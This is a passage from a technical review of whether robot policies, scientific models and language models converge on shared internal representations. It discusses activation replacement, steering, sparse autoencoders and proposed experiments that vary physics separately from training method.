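| Backbone and benchmark | Pretrained | Pretrained, vision encoder frozen | From scratch |
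|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B, Calvin (tasks out of 5) | 3.86 | 2.86 | 1.38 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B, Calvin | 4.06 | 2.82 | 1.77 |
| PaliGemma, Calvin | 3.51 | 0.50 | 1.13 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B, SimplerEnv | 48.0% | 24.0% | 15.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B, SimplerEnv | 46.8% | 25.5% | 18.2% |
| PaliGemma, SimplerEnv | 55.3% | 13.3% | 14.5% |

Pretraining helped a great deal in every case. But with PaliGemma, freezing the pretrained vision encoder gave worse results on Calvin than no pretraining at all. PaliGemma's visual features were a good starting point for learning to control the arm, but they needed further training on that task. Freezing the word vectors made little difference for any of the three models.

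The researchers identify the vision encoder as the main bottleneck. To check that the problem wasn't just the unfamiliar look of simulated images, they trained another backbone, Qwen3-VL 4B, to predict robot actions from real photographs. They then froze its vision encoder and trained the policy as usual. Success on SimplerEnv was 45.7% if the encoder had been free to change during the extra training, 28.0% if it had not, and 27.6% with no extra training.

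So the encoder had learned something from robot data that web training had not provided. It may have learned about actions, as the researchers argue, or just better features for photographs of tabletops. Training the encoder on the same photographs without the actions would help separate the two explanations.

General ability did not reliably predict which backbone would work best. Across the nine public models, the correlation between a general score and robot performance was 0.84 on Calvin, −0.36 on SimplerEnv and −0.19 on Libero-10. Kosmos-2, the smallest model, came last on Calvin and first on SimplerEnv. Extra training on robot-related questions, such as pointing to a location or judging distances, also did not improve control on Calvin.

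These correlations rest on little data. Six of the nine models belong to the Qwen family, so even the strong result on Calvin could reflect one family's advantage. The general scores for the other three came from different tests, and the researchers adjusted them downwards by hand. Each SimplerEnv score comes from only 96 attempts, so its standard error is about five percentage points.

These experiments measure task success, not representations, so they don't directly test the platonic representation hypothesis. Still, a researcher can't assume that a more capable VLM already contains the features a robot needs.

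### How action training changes the backbone

Robot training changes a backbone because it adjusts every weight that contributed to errors in the predicted actions, including inherited weights. Suppose an inherited feature has strength $h = 1$, a new weight $v = 1$ multiplies it, and the robot needs the command $vh = 2$. If training adjusts both numbers in small steps, each rises to about 1.41. If engineers freeze $h$, then $v$ rises to 2. The command is the same either way, but the inherited feature becomes 41% stronger when it isn't frozen.

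With a second new weight between the other two, three numbers would share the adjustment and $h$ would rise by only 26%. *Action QFormer* (Ji, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses a more elaborate version of this idea. It places a set of trainable vectors, called queries, between the backbone and the part that outputs actions. The queries first combine with the instruction and then pick out relevant information from the image. Training can change what the queries pick out, so the backbone needs to change less.

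Ji and colleagues tested the method on robots that trained only in simulation and then navigated real rooms. Average task success rose from 18.8% with a direct connection to 56.3% with queries. With the instruction held fixed, the share of correct actions rose from 22.5% to 75.5%. They also report that the queries reduced widespread changes to the backbone while leaving room for targeted ones. They don't recommend preventing all change, because some is needed to turn visual and language features into a form suited to action.

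OpenVLA and OpenVLA-OFT differed most in their last layers. Grant and colleagues take this as evidence that robot training reshapes roughly the final third of the backbone and leaves the rest intact. But both models had already been trained on robot data, so comparing them can't reveal changes they share. OpenVLA-OFT is also trained with LoRA, which limits change by design. Measuring how much robot training changed the backbone would require comparing each VLA with the original VLM on the same images.

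Even then, a large change wouldn't show whether VLAs converge, because robot training could move two different backbones toward the same new features or move them apart.

### Replaying one task during another

Grant and colleagues looked for common mechanisms by changing activations while the robot was moving. They ran more than 420,000 simulated episodes with the five VLAs and ACT, a policy without language. They recorded a VLA's activations as it performed task A, then wrote these over its activations as it faced the scene for task B. If the robot moved as in task A, they counted this as an override. For each time step they calculated

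$$\Delta_t = \cos(a_t, a_t^A) - \cos(a_t, a_t^B),$$

where $a_t$ is the action after the replacement, and $a_t^A$ and $a_t^B$ are the normal actions for the two tasks. A positive value means that the robot moved more as it would in task A. The main measure leaves out steps in which the difference is smaller than 0.05.

| VLA | Override rate | Success at task B |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 99.6% | 2.6% |
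| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.4% | 5.0% |
| X-VLA | 99.8% | 0.0% |
| SmolVLA | 52.1% | 0.0% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 57.0% | 0.0% |

The researchers conclude that VLAs learn motor programs tied to fixed positions in the workspace. A test of π0.5 on a real arm seems to support this. They recorded the model's activations during a task, moved the object 10 to 15 cm, and replayed the activations. In all 50 trials, the arm went to the object's old position.

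However, the activations replaced in π0.5 were in the last two of the action expert's 18 layers. Very little computation remains between those layers and the motor command, so even a policy that understood the scene perfectly would probably repeat the old movement. Without the replacement, the same policy went to the object's new position. The replay therefore shows that the late layers hold a specific movement, but it doesn't show that the policy normally ignores where objects are.

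Tests that don't alter the activations provide better evidence for that. In one benchmark that Grant and colleagues cite, small changes in object position reduced the success rates of OpenVLA and an earlier version of π0.5 to zero, and π0.5 itself succeeded at most 38% of the time.

The lower override rates should also be compared with chance. When the researchers put random activations of the same size into π0.5, the robot's actions were closer to task A about half the time, as expected by chance. By that standard, SmolVLA's 52.1% is weak evidence of an override. It is the average of 78.6% for replacements in the action expert and 25.6% for replacements in the backbone, and only the first figure suggests an override.

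Results for some VLAs also depend heavily on the method of measurement. X-VLA's rate falls from 99.8% to 39.5% when the 60% of steps that were too close to call are included. GR00T's rate falls to 6.7% when the measure compares the gripper's velocity instead of the full action. The five VLAs may therefore differ less, or more, than the headline figures suggest.

### All five encode the instruction, but they use it differently

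A simple classifier could identify the type of instruction, such as correct, empty or negated ("don't pick up the cup"), from the late layers of all five VLAs with over 99% accuracy. This is weak evidence of shared meaning, because a classifier can recognise an empty instruction even in a network that doesn't represent what instructions mean.

Taking the instruction away was more informative. Grant and colleagues did this on two sets of tasks. In the first set, the scene usually reveals which object to move. In the second, one scene allows several goals. The table gives success rates with the correct instruction and with none:

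| VLA | Revealing scene, correct | Revealing scene, none | Ambiguous scene, correct | Ambiguous scene, none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 91.0% | 31.6% | 92.6% | 5.8% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100.0% | 96.0% | 98.0% | 12.0% |
| X-VLA | 100.0% | 60.0% | 94.0% | 10.0% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 93.0% | 70.0% | 97.0% | 0.0% |
| SmolVLA | 89.2% | 0.0% | – | – |

In the ambiguous scene, the four VLAs tested all failed without an instruction. We can infer little about their internals from this agreement, since no policy could reliably guess the goal. In the scenes that revealed the goal, success without an instruction ranged from 0% to 96%. The VLAs had all learned to do the tasks, but OpenVLA-OFT hardly needed the instruction, while SmolVLA could not do them without it.

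The researchers also looked for the activations that represent the goal. They replaced the instruction with meaningless filler words of the same length, then edited the backbone's activations to restore the real instruction's effect. In π0.5, adding a single direction in one layer led the robot to complete the chosen task in 113 of 150 attempts. A random direction worked in 6, and the direction for another task in 2. Edits to the backbone also restored the goal in SmolVLA, X-VLA and GR00T, but similar edits failed in OpenVLA-OFT.

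In four VLAs, the backbone encodes the goal, and damage to the action expert tends to send the arm to the wrong place. This division of labour follows partly from the design, because the instruction enters through the backbone and the action expert produces the movement. Two VLAs could therefore divide the work this way without sharing any features.

The form of the goal signal varies between models. In π0.5, a single direction works at every word of the instruction, but that kind of edit failed in all 150 attempts in SmolVLA because each word position needs its own change. In X-VLA, the signal spreads into the part of the backbone that represents the image, and the edit has to cover that part too. Steering each model therefore requires a different method.

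### Shared labels without shared features

Sparse autoencoders seem to offer a more detailed comparison, but features with the same label in different VLAs may not be equivalent. Grant and colleagues trained more than 520 autoencoders on the five VLAs and found features for 79 named concepts of motion, objects and space. The lists for different VLAs overlap heavily. However, they trained each autoencoder on one model, and they note that this gives each model its own feature space. Two features labeled "grasp" may fire at different moments, and only one of them may influence the arm. Switching off a single feature had no effect on success in 28% to 92% of cases, depending on the VLA.

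The autoencoder's settings can also create apparent differences between VLAs. The researchers replaced each model's activations with an autoencoder's reconstruction, either of each action position separately or of the average over all positions. Switching from separate positions to the average cut OpenVLA-OFT's success rate from 80% to 7% but raised X-VLA's from 51% to 80%. OpenVLA-OFT's drop disappeared when the researchers kept the part of the activation that the autoencoder couldn't reconstruct, so the contrast doesn't show a deep difference in how the two models organise a movement.

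Broader labels make it even harder to tell whether policies share features. In *Beyond Task Success*, Mai, Zhu and Do (2026) compared seven policies, some of them world-action models that also predict the future. They trained a separate autoencoder for each kind of activation in each policy. They then classified each feature as memorised, reactive or predictive, using seven statistics such as how long it stays active and how well it predicts later actions. A feature for closing the gripper and a feature for lifting a bowl could both count as reactive. If two policies have the same share of reactive features, they may use time in similar ways, but we can't infer from this whether their features match.

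Some researchers train one dictionary on several models at once, which gives all the models the same list of features. But the training rewards or enforces a match, so the shared list may not show that the models learned the same features independently. The special layers that engineers use to make stitched policies compatible have the same weakness.

A test of universality also needs separately trained policies. Retraining the autoencoder with five seeds on one policy would show only how stable the dictionary is, as the Llama 3 comparison did.

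### Which features to expect in another VLA

If two VLAs have the same backbone, it is reasonable to expect both to have the same features for common objects and words, especially in the early and middle layers of the language model. There is less reason to expect shared features in the last layers and in the vision encoder, which often has to change for the robot to work well. If the backbones differ, there is no more reason to expect shared features than there is for the VLMs themselves, and robot training may make them less likely.

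A researcher also needs to check that the feature still affects behaviour. The emoji policies and the VLAs that ignored their instructions suggest that a network can inherit a concept and make little use of it. This matters for safety because the arm may still squeeze an egg too hard even when a monitor detects "fragile object" in the VLA's backbone.

Features that control movement have no counterpart in the original VLM. They were learned from robot data, whether they are in an action expert or in altered parts of the backbone, so the success of universality research on language models is no reason to expect them to recur across policies. The similar overrides in π0.5 and X-VLA are no reason either, because they show only that late activations determine the movement in both models. The human-to-robot alignment that Kareer and colleagues found doesn't help, because it was within one model.

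### An experiment to separate inheritance from convergence

The best test would use several backbones that share no vision encoder or language model. Researchers would train each on the same robot data with the same kind of action expert, using several seeds. They would record activations on one fixed set of robot observations before and after training. Training the same architectures from random weights would show how much similarity robot data can produce without inheritance.

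Suppose two backbones have a similarity of 0.50 before robot training, after correction for chance. Three possible results would have quite different meanings:

| After robot training | Policies trained from scratch | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.10 | The VLAs inherited most of their agreement |
| 0.70 | 0.65 | Robot training makes policies agree, with or without pretraining |
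| 0.20 | 0.15 | Robot training removed inherited agreement and put little in its place |

An unchanged score of 0.50 could still be misleading, because training might erase old shared features and create an equal amount of new agreement. Comparing each VLA with its own original backbone would show whether this happened. Action experts have no earlier version, so the control would have to be untrained experts given the same inputs. Researchers should also score the vision encoder, the language model and the expert separately, since a high average could hide disagreement in the expert, which moves the arm.

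Zhang, Chen and colleagues have already trained many of the policies this experiment needs, using different backbones on the same robot data and from-scratch versions of three of them. The experiment would still require recording the activations, adding seeds, and choosing backbones from separate families. The from-scratch policies are a weak point because they completed fewer than two of Calvin's five tasks on average. If their features differed from one another, that could be because they had not learned the tasks. They would need more robot data, or easier tasks, until they performed about as well as the pretrained policies.

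## Is physics the cause, or are training method and data?

A walking policy and a language model differ in too many ways for a direct comparison to show what physics contributes. The policy controls a body, but it is also much smaller, learns one skill, starts from random weights and collects its own training data. If its features are less universal, any of these differences could be the reason. Some other networks make better comparisons because they differ in fewer ways.

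### Physics without control

A neural-network interatomic potential takes the positions of atoms and predicts their energy and the force on each one. Its training labels come from quantum-mechanical calculations, so for a given method each arrangement of atoms has one correct energy. The task has none of the redundancy of a robot arm, and the network's output never changes its next input. If shared physics were enough to make networks converge on the same features, it should do so here.

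Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models*, compared 59 models of molecules, materials and proteins, including a few general language models. They mainly used a version of CKA that counts only pairs of inputs that are close neighbours in both models. Agreement between models that read a molecule as a text string and models that read its atoms' positions in space was higher than earlier work had found between language and vision models. The string lists the atoms and their bonds, and the test molecules were near their lowest-energy shapes, so the text nearly determined the positions.

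On inorganic materials, the models that predicted energy more accurately were also more similar to the most accurate one, UMA Medium. Shared data could explain part of this trend. The training data for UMA and several other models included the collection that supplied the test materials, and training on that collection would both reduce a model's error and make it more like UMA. But the trend also appeared among models of different sizes with the same design and training data, where shared data can't explain it.

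For materials like those in training, the choice of training data strongly affected how similar the models' representations were. Two models with different designs and the same data were more alike than two with the same design and different data. The laws of physics were the same in every dataset, and only the examples differed. One potential, MACE-OFF, predicted the energies of small molecules well, but its representation had little in common with those of the other accurate models, so even accurate predictions didn't guarantee a shared representation.

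Edamadaka and colleagues then tested molecules unlike anything most of the potentials had trained on. To find out whether two models held the same information, they took each input's nearest neighbour in model $f$ and looked up its rank among that input's neighbours in model $g$:

$$\Delta(f\to g) \approx \frac{2}{N}\,\big\langle r^{g} \,\big|\, r^{f}=1 \big\rangle$$

Here $N$ is the number of inputs and the angle brackets denote an average. With 1,000 inputs, an average rank of 10 gives 0.02, so $f$'s neighbours are also close in $g$. An average rank of 500 gives 1, the value expected for unrelated models.

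On the unfamiliar molecules, nearly all the models had low values in both directions and predicted energy badly. Edamadaka and colleagues conclude that the models had collapsed onto similar representations that lacked important chemical information. The models now clustered by architecture instead of training data. They agreed less on close neighbours than they did for familiar materials, so they shared mostly coarse structure. Untrained language models also agree, probably because of their common design, and something similar may be happening here. Robot policies could give the same false impression of convergence if a researcher tested them in states that none of them had learned to handle.

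An earlier version of the paper, which covered 49 models, was more cautious. It reported "some hint" of convergence and only modest agreement between different kinds of input for molecules and materials.

The most useful comparison in the study is between two versions of a potential called Orb V3. Rotating a molecule leaves its energy unchanged and rotates the forces with it. Some architectures guarantee this, but Orb V3 does not. One version of Orb V3 calculates forces from the slope of its predicted energy, and its training penalises predictions that change wrongly under rotation. The other predicts forces directly and is trained without that penalty. The first version was strongly aligned with architectures that have the symmetry built in, and the second only weakly. Both versions modelled the same physics, and some pairs also had the same training data and almost the same number of parameters.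 They differed in how strictly the method enforced physical rules. Because both the penalty and the way of calculating forces changed, the comparison can't show which mattered more.

Other work on scientific models finds common structure, though it doesn't isolate physics as the cause. Imperial College London's *Imperial study finds AI models share a common "language" for materials* reports that researchers mapped seven separately trained potentials into one space and found the same arrangement of the chemical elements in all seven. The mapping used anchors, like the relative representations used to stitch robot policies, so it may have removed some of the differences between the models.

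In *The Platonic Universe*, Borrell, Dillmann and colleagues gave images and spectra of galaxies to eleven families of models, without training them further on astronomy. They then used linear predictors to estimate redshift, stellar mass and the rate of star formation from the models' activations. Models whose activations made these quantities easier to predict agreed more about which galaxies were closest to each other in the activations, but not about overall distances. This held even between spectra and images. Most of these families were built for general image tasks, so a training objective about physics isn't necessary for this kind of agreement.

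### Predicting what actions will do

World models are closer to robot control because they predict the effects of actions. Li and colleagues trained them in five simulated environments: two navigation tasks, pushing a block, moving a rope and moving a pile of small particles. Each model had a frozen vision encoder, which turned images into features, and a six-layer transformer that predicted the next features from past features and actions. The researchers varied the encoder but kept the predictor's design and each environment's data the same.

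They compared each predictor with a reference predictor that used the smallest DINOv2 encoder. After one epoch (a full pass through the data), the similarity between predictors' internal features was often lower than the similarity between the raw encoder features. By the tenth epoch, it had usually risen again among predictors with transformer encoders. Many predictors had not become more like their own encoders, however, so the rise was not simply a return to the encoders' geometry. The overall pattern lasted through about 50 epochs, although similarity did not keep rising.

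The predictors all had the same architecture, so predictor architecture cannot explain the persistent gap between these predictors and those with a convolutional ResNet encoder. Each predictor was trained to output the future features of its own encoder, so the ResNet predictors had different targets as well as different inputs, even though they modelled the same world.

More similar geometry also did not always go with better planning. In one maze, planning with the ResNet predictor succeeded 76% of the time, compared with 72% to 74% for the three larger DINOv2 encoders, even though the ResNet predictor was less similar to the reference.

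Li and colleagues tested whether the predictors could use each other's representations by joining the first three layers of one to the last three of another. They trained small networks to connect the parts and measured planning success. They left out ResNet because its features did not fit the interface. On their own, the DINOv2 predictor succeeded in 100% of attempts in PointMaze and 90% in a harder environment called Wall, the SigLIP predictor in 100% and 86%, and the MAE predictor in 88% and 56%.

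| First three layers | Last three layers | PointMaze | Wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | SigLIP | 90% | 62% |
| SigLIP | DINOv2 | 76% | 64% |
| DINOv2 | MAE | 84% | 42% |
| SigLIP | MAE | 88% | 50% |
| MAE | DINOv2 | 74% | 2% |
| MAE | SigLIP | 72% | 0% |

Li and colleagues attribute the failures in Wall to the weakness of the MAE predictor. But the predictor's last three layers worked nearly as well with another model's early layers as with their own. The failures occurred only when its early layers fed a different predictor's late layers. The early layers may have lacked information that the other predictors' late layers needed, or the connecting network may have been unable to extract it. Mutual k-NN can't reveal this kind of mismatch because it gives the same score in both directions.

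The study supports the idea that predicting the same physical world can make networks more alike. However, the predictors also shared a design and training data, and no comparison changed only the physics. A policy could also ignore much of what a world model has to predict and still choose good actions.

### Reinforcement learning without physics

Language models allow the opposite comparison, because they can undergo reinforcement learning without controlling a body. People who discuss AI online sometimes argue that more reinforcement learning weakens the case for convergence, mainly because a model learning from its own attempts reinforces its early successes, as in robot training. They also cite the growing share of computing power that developers devote to this stage, as with xAI's Grok 4, which reportedly used as much for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. But computing power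 is a poor guide to how much a model changes, because much of what reinforcement learning uses goes into generating attempts.

The mechanism is real, but language models usually start reinforcement learning with features from pretraining, and studies of their internals suggest that the models keep most of these features.

Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared the weights of published models before and after training. Reinforcement learning left between 68.5% and 96% of weights unchanged, counting differences of up to 0.00001 as no change. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce example answers, left only 6% to 15% unchanged. The weights that reinforcement learning changed were spread across nearly all layers.

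They also trained one model twice with different seeds. Each run changed 36.7% of the weights, and about 60.5% of the weights that changed in one run also changed in the other. Two random selections of that size would share 36.7%. So about 22% of all weights changed in both runs and 14.5% changed in each run alone. Of the weights that changed at all, fewer than half changed in both:

$$\frac{22.2}{22.2 + 14.5 + 14.5} \approx 43\%$$

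Both the seeds and the common starting model therefore influenced which weights changed. This does not show whether the weights moved in the same direction or produced the same features.

The test also leaves out the feedback loop that the argument about online training depends on, in which early accidents change what the model trains on later. It appears to have used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from a fixed set of better and worse answers. Mukherjee and colleagues compared a DPO run with one that learned from its own attempts, starting from the same model but with different data and seeds. Of the weights that DPO changed, 59.1% also changed in the other run, against 23% expected by chance. The starting model seems to have a lasting influence even when the training methods differ this much.

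Mukherjee and colleagues conclude that how much fine-tuning changes a model's weights depends mainly on how close the training data are to what the model would already produce, so reinforcement learning itself may not be what keeps the changes small. In the models they examined, fine-tuning on correct answers that the models had generated themselves left between 69% and 91% of the weights unchanged, while DPO on unfamiliar answers left only about 7% unchanged.

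Studies of features point the same way. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (not the team behind the lattice hypothesis), trained copies of the same language model on the same problems by two methods. One copy learned from a teacher's worked solutions, and the other from rewards for correct final answers. They then trained a crosscoder, which is a sparse autoencoder that describes several models with one list of features. Each feature has a separate output vector for each model, and the lengths of these vectors indicate where it matters:

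$$\text{share} = \frac{\lVert w_{\text{tuned}}\rVert_1}{\lVert w_{\text{base}}\rVert_1+\lVert w_{\text{tuned}}\rVert_1}$$

A share of 0.5 means the feature contributes equally to both models, and a share of 1 means only the tuned model has it. Most features were near 0.5 under both methods, but supervised fine-tuning produced many features with shares above 0.8, while reinforcement learning produced few. As with any shared dictionary, the absolute numbers may exaggerate the overlap, but the difference between the methods is more convincing because both went through the same analysis.

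The crosscoder study also reports that the features most specific to the reinforcement-learned model kept changing for most of training. That would fit the argument that this kind of training depends heavily on its path. However, the researchers trained a separate crosscoder for each checkpoint, and they warn elsewhere that separate crosscoders can yield entirely different features, so some of the apparent change may come from the crosscoders.

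Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, avoided this problem by training one sparse autoencoder per layer on activations from the original model and all its checkpoints together. They used a small language model that had learned to solve mathematics problems. Most of the change involved about ten features, many of them related to formatting, such as line breaks and mathematical symbols. The largest change in a feature's average activation was 0.013 in an early layer and 0.060 near the output. A table elsewhere in the paper lists changes of up to 0.81, so the trend across layers is more reliable than the exact sizes.

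The feature changes produced by four reinforcement learning algorithms had an average rank correlation of 0.42, and every pair was positively correlated. For one pair of algorithms, the lists of most weakened features overlapped by 61% and the lists of most strengthened features by 28%. The algorithms therefore changed the model's features in partly similar ways, but these runs don't show how much changing only the random seed would matter.

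Most of the gain in this experiment came from presenting answers in the required format. Longer training also raised mathematical accuracy, scored without regard to formatting, from 30% to 41%. Small changes during a short run therefore don't rule out larger ones later. The best evidence from a long run comes from DeepSeek-R1-Zero, in which Mukherjee and colleagues found 86% of the weights unchanged after more than 8,000 training steps.

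The online argument is stronger for policies that learn from scratch than for pretrained language models. If two language models already share features, a modest amount of reinforcement learning will probably leave most of those features in place, but the agreement would come from pretraining. None of these studies compares two independently pretrained models before and after reinforcement learning.

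### What each comparison changes

The table sets these cases beside some of the earlier ones. "Common origin" means that the networks started from the same pretrained weights.

| Comparison | Physics | Objective | Architecture | Training data | Common origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models of materials | same laws | similar | varied | varied | mostly no |
| Two versions of Orb V3 | same laws | different | nearly the same | same in some pairs | unclear |
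| World models | same in each environment | same form, different targets | same predictor, different encoders | same in each environment | no |
| DQN and PPO in a maze | none | different | same | collected separately | no |
| Robot policies with different action outputs | same | different | same backbone | same tasks | yes |
| Language model, two seeds | none | same | same | same | yes |
| Language model, two training methods | none | different | same | same problems, different solutions | yes |
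| Walking policy and language model | only for the robot | different | different | different | no |

Only the comparison in the last row varies the physics, and it changes everything else too. Of the others, the Orb V3 comparison comes closest, but it varies how training enforces the physics rather than the physics itself. We therefore can't tell from these cases how much physical constraints contribute to convergence.

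The evidence about training objectives is better. Networks trained with DQN and PPO organised their representations of the same maze differently. In the vision-language-action models that Grant and colleagues compared, switching from discrete to continuous action outputs changed the late layers more than training on a different set of tasks did. That switch also replaced part of the network, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the objective either.

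Imitation and reinforcement learning are particularly hard to compare because their effects seem to depend on the starting point. For language models, copying a teacher's solutions changes the internals more than reinforcement learning does. For robot policies trained from scratch, imitation probably makes behaviour more predictable. In both cases, the source of the data may matter more than the name of the training method.

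### The missing experiment

A direct test would train one body on one task and vary the physical constraints separately from the training method. The two-motor problem shows how to tighten a constraint without changing the reward. The forces must still satisfy $a+b=1$, but now neither motor can push harder than $m$. The possible values of $a$ are

$$1-m \le a \le m,$$

a range of width $2m-1$. With $m=1$ the first motor can supply anything from none of the force to all of it. With $m=0.6$ it must supply between 0.4 and 0.6, and with $m=0.5$ only an equal split works. Every working solution earns the same reward throughout, so any narrowing comes from the motors' limits.

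Researchers could lower a four-legged robot's maximum motor torque in four steps, keeping the target speed and reward fixed, until the robot can only just walk. They would first search for varied gaits, as Cully and colleagues did for their six-legged robot, to check that lowering the torque shrinks the range of successful gaits.

At each step, they would train the same network in four ways:

| | Recorded data | Data from the policy's own runs |
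|---|---|---|
| **Copy an expert's actions** | ordinary imitation | the expert labels each state the policy reaches |
| **Increase reward** | reinforcement learning from recordings | ordinary reinforcement learning |

This separates the objective from the source of the data. Ordinary comparisons of imitation and reinforcement learning change both at once. The recordings should come from several experts with different gaits, so that the policies don't copy one expert's habits. With ten seeds for each combination, the experiment needs 160 small policies. That is feasible, because one research group trained a separate expert for each of about a thousand simulated robots.

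If physics causes convergence, tighter torque limits should make the policies' internals more alike even when their training methods differ. If training method or data is the main cause, internals should be similar only among policies trained in the same way, whatever the torque limit. The policies' gaits could also converge while their internals remain different.

Tighter limits would also restrict the states that the robots visit, so researchers would have to pool states from all four torque settings and include the usual untrained controls. They would need a version of the task that is harder for a reason unrelated to the body, such as a longer sequence of commands to remember. Harder tasks made the dynamics of recurrent networks more alike even without a body, so the results would suggest that physics is the cause only if the torque limits had a larger effect than an equally difficult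 memory task.
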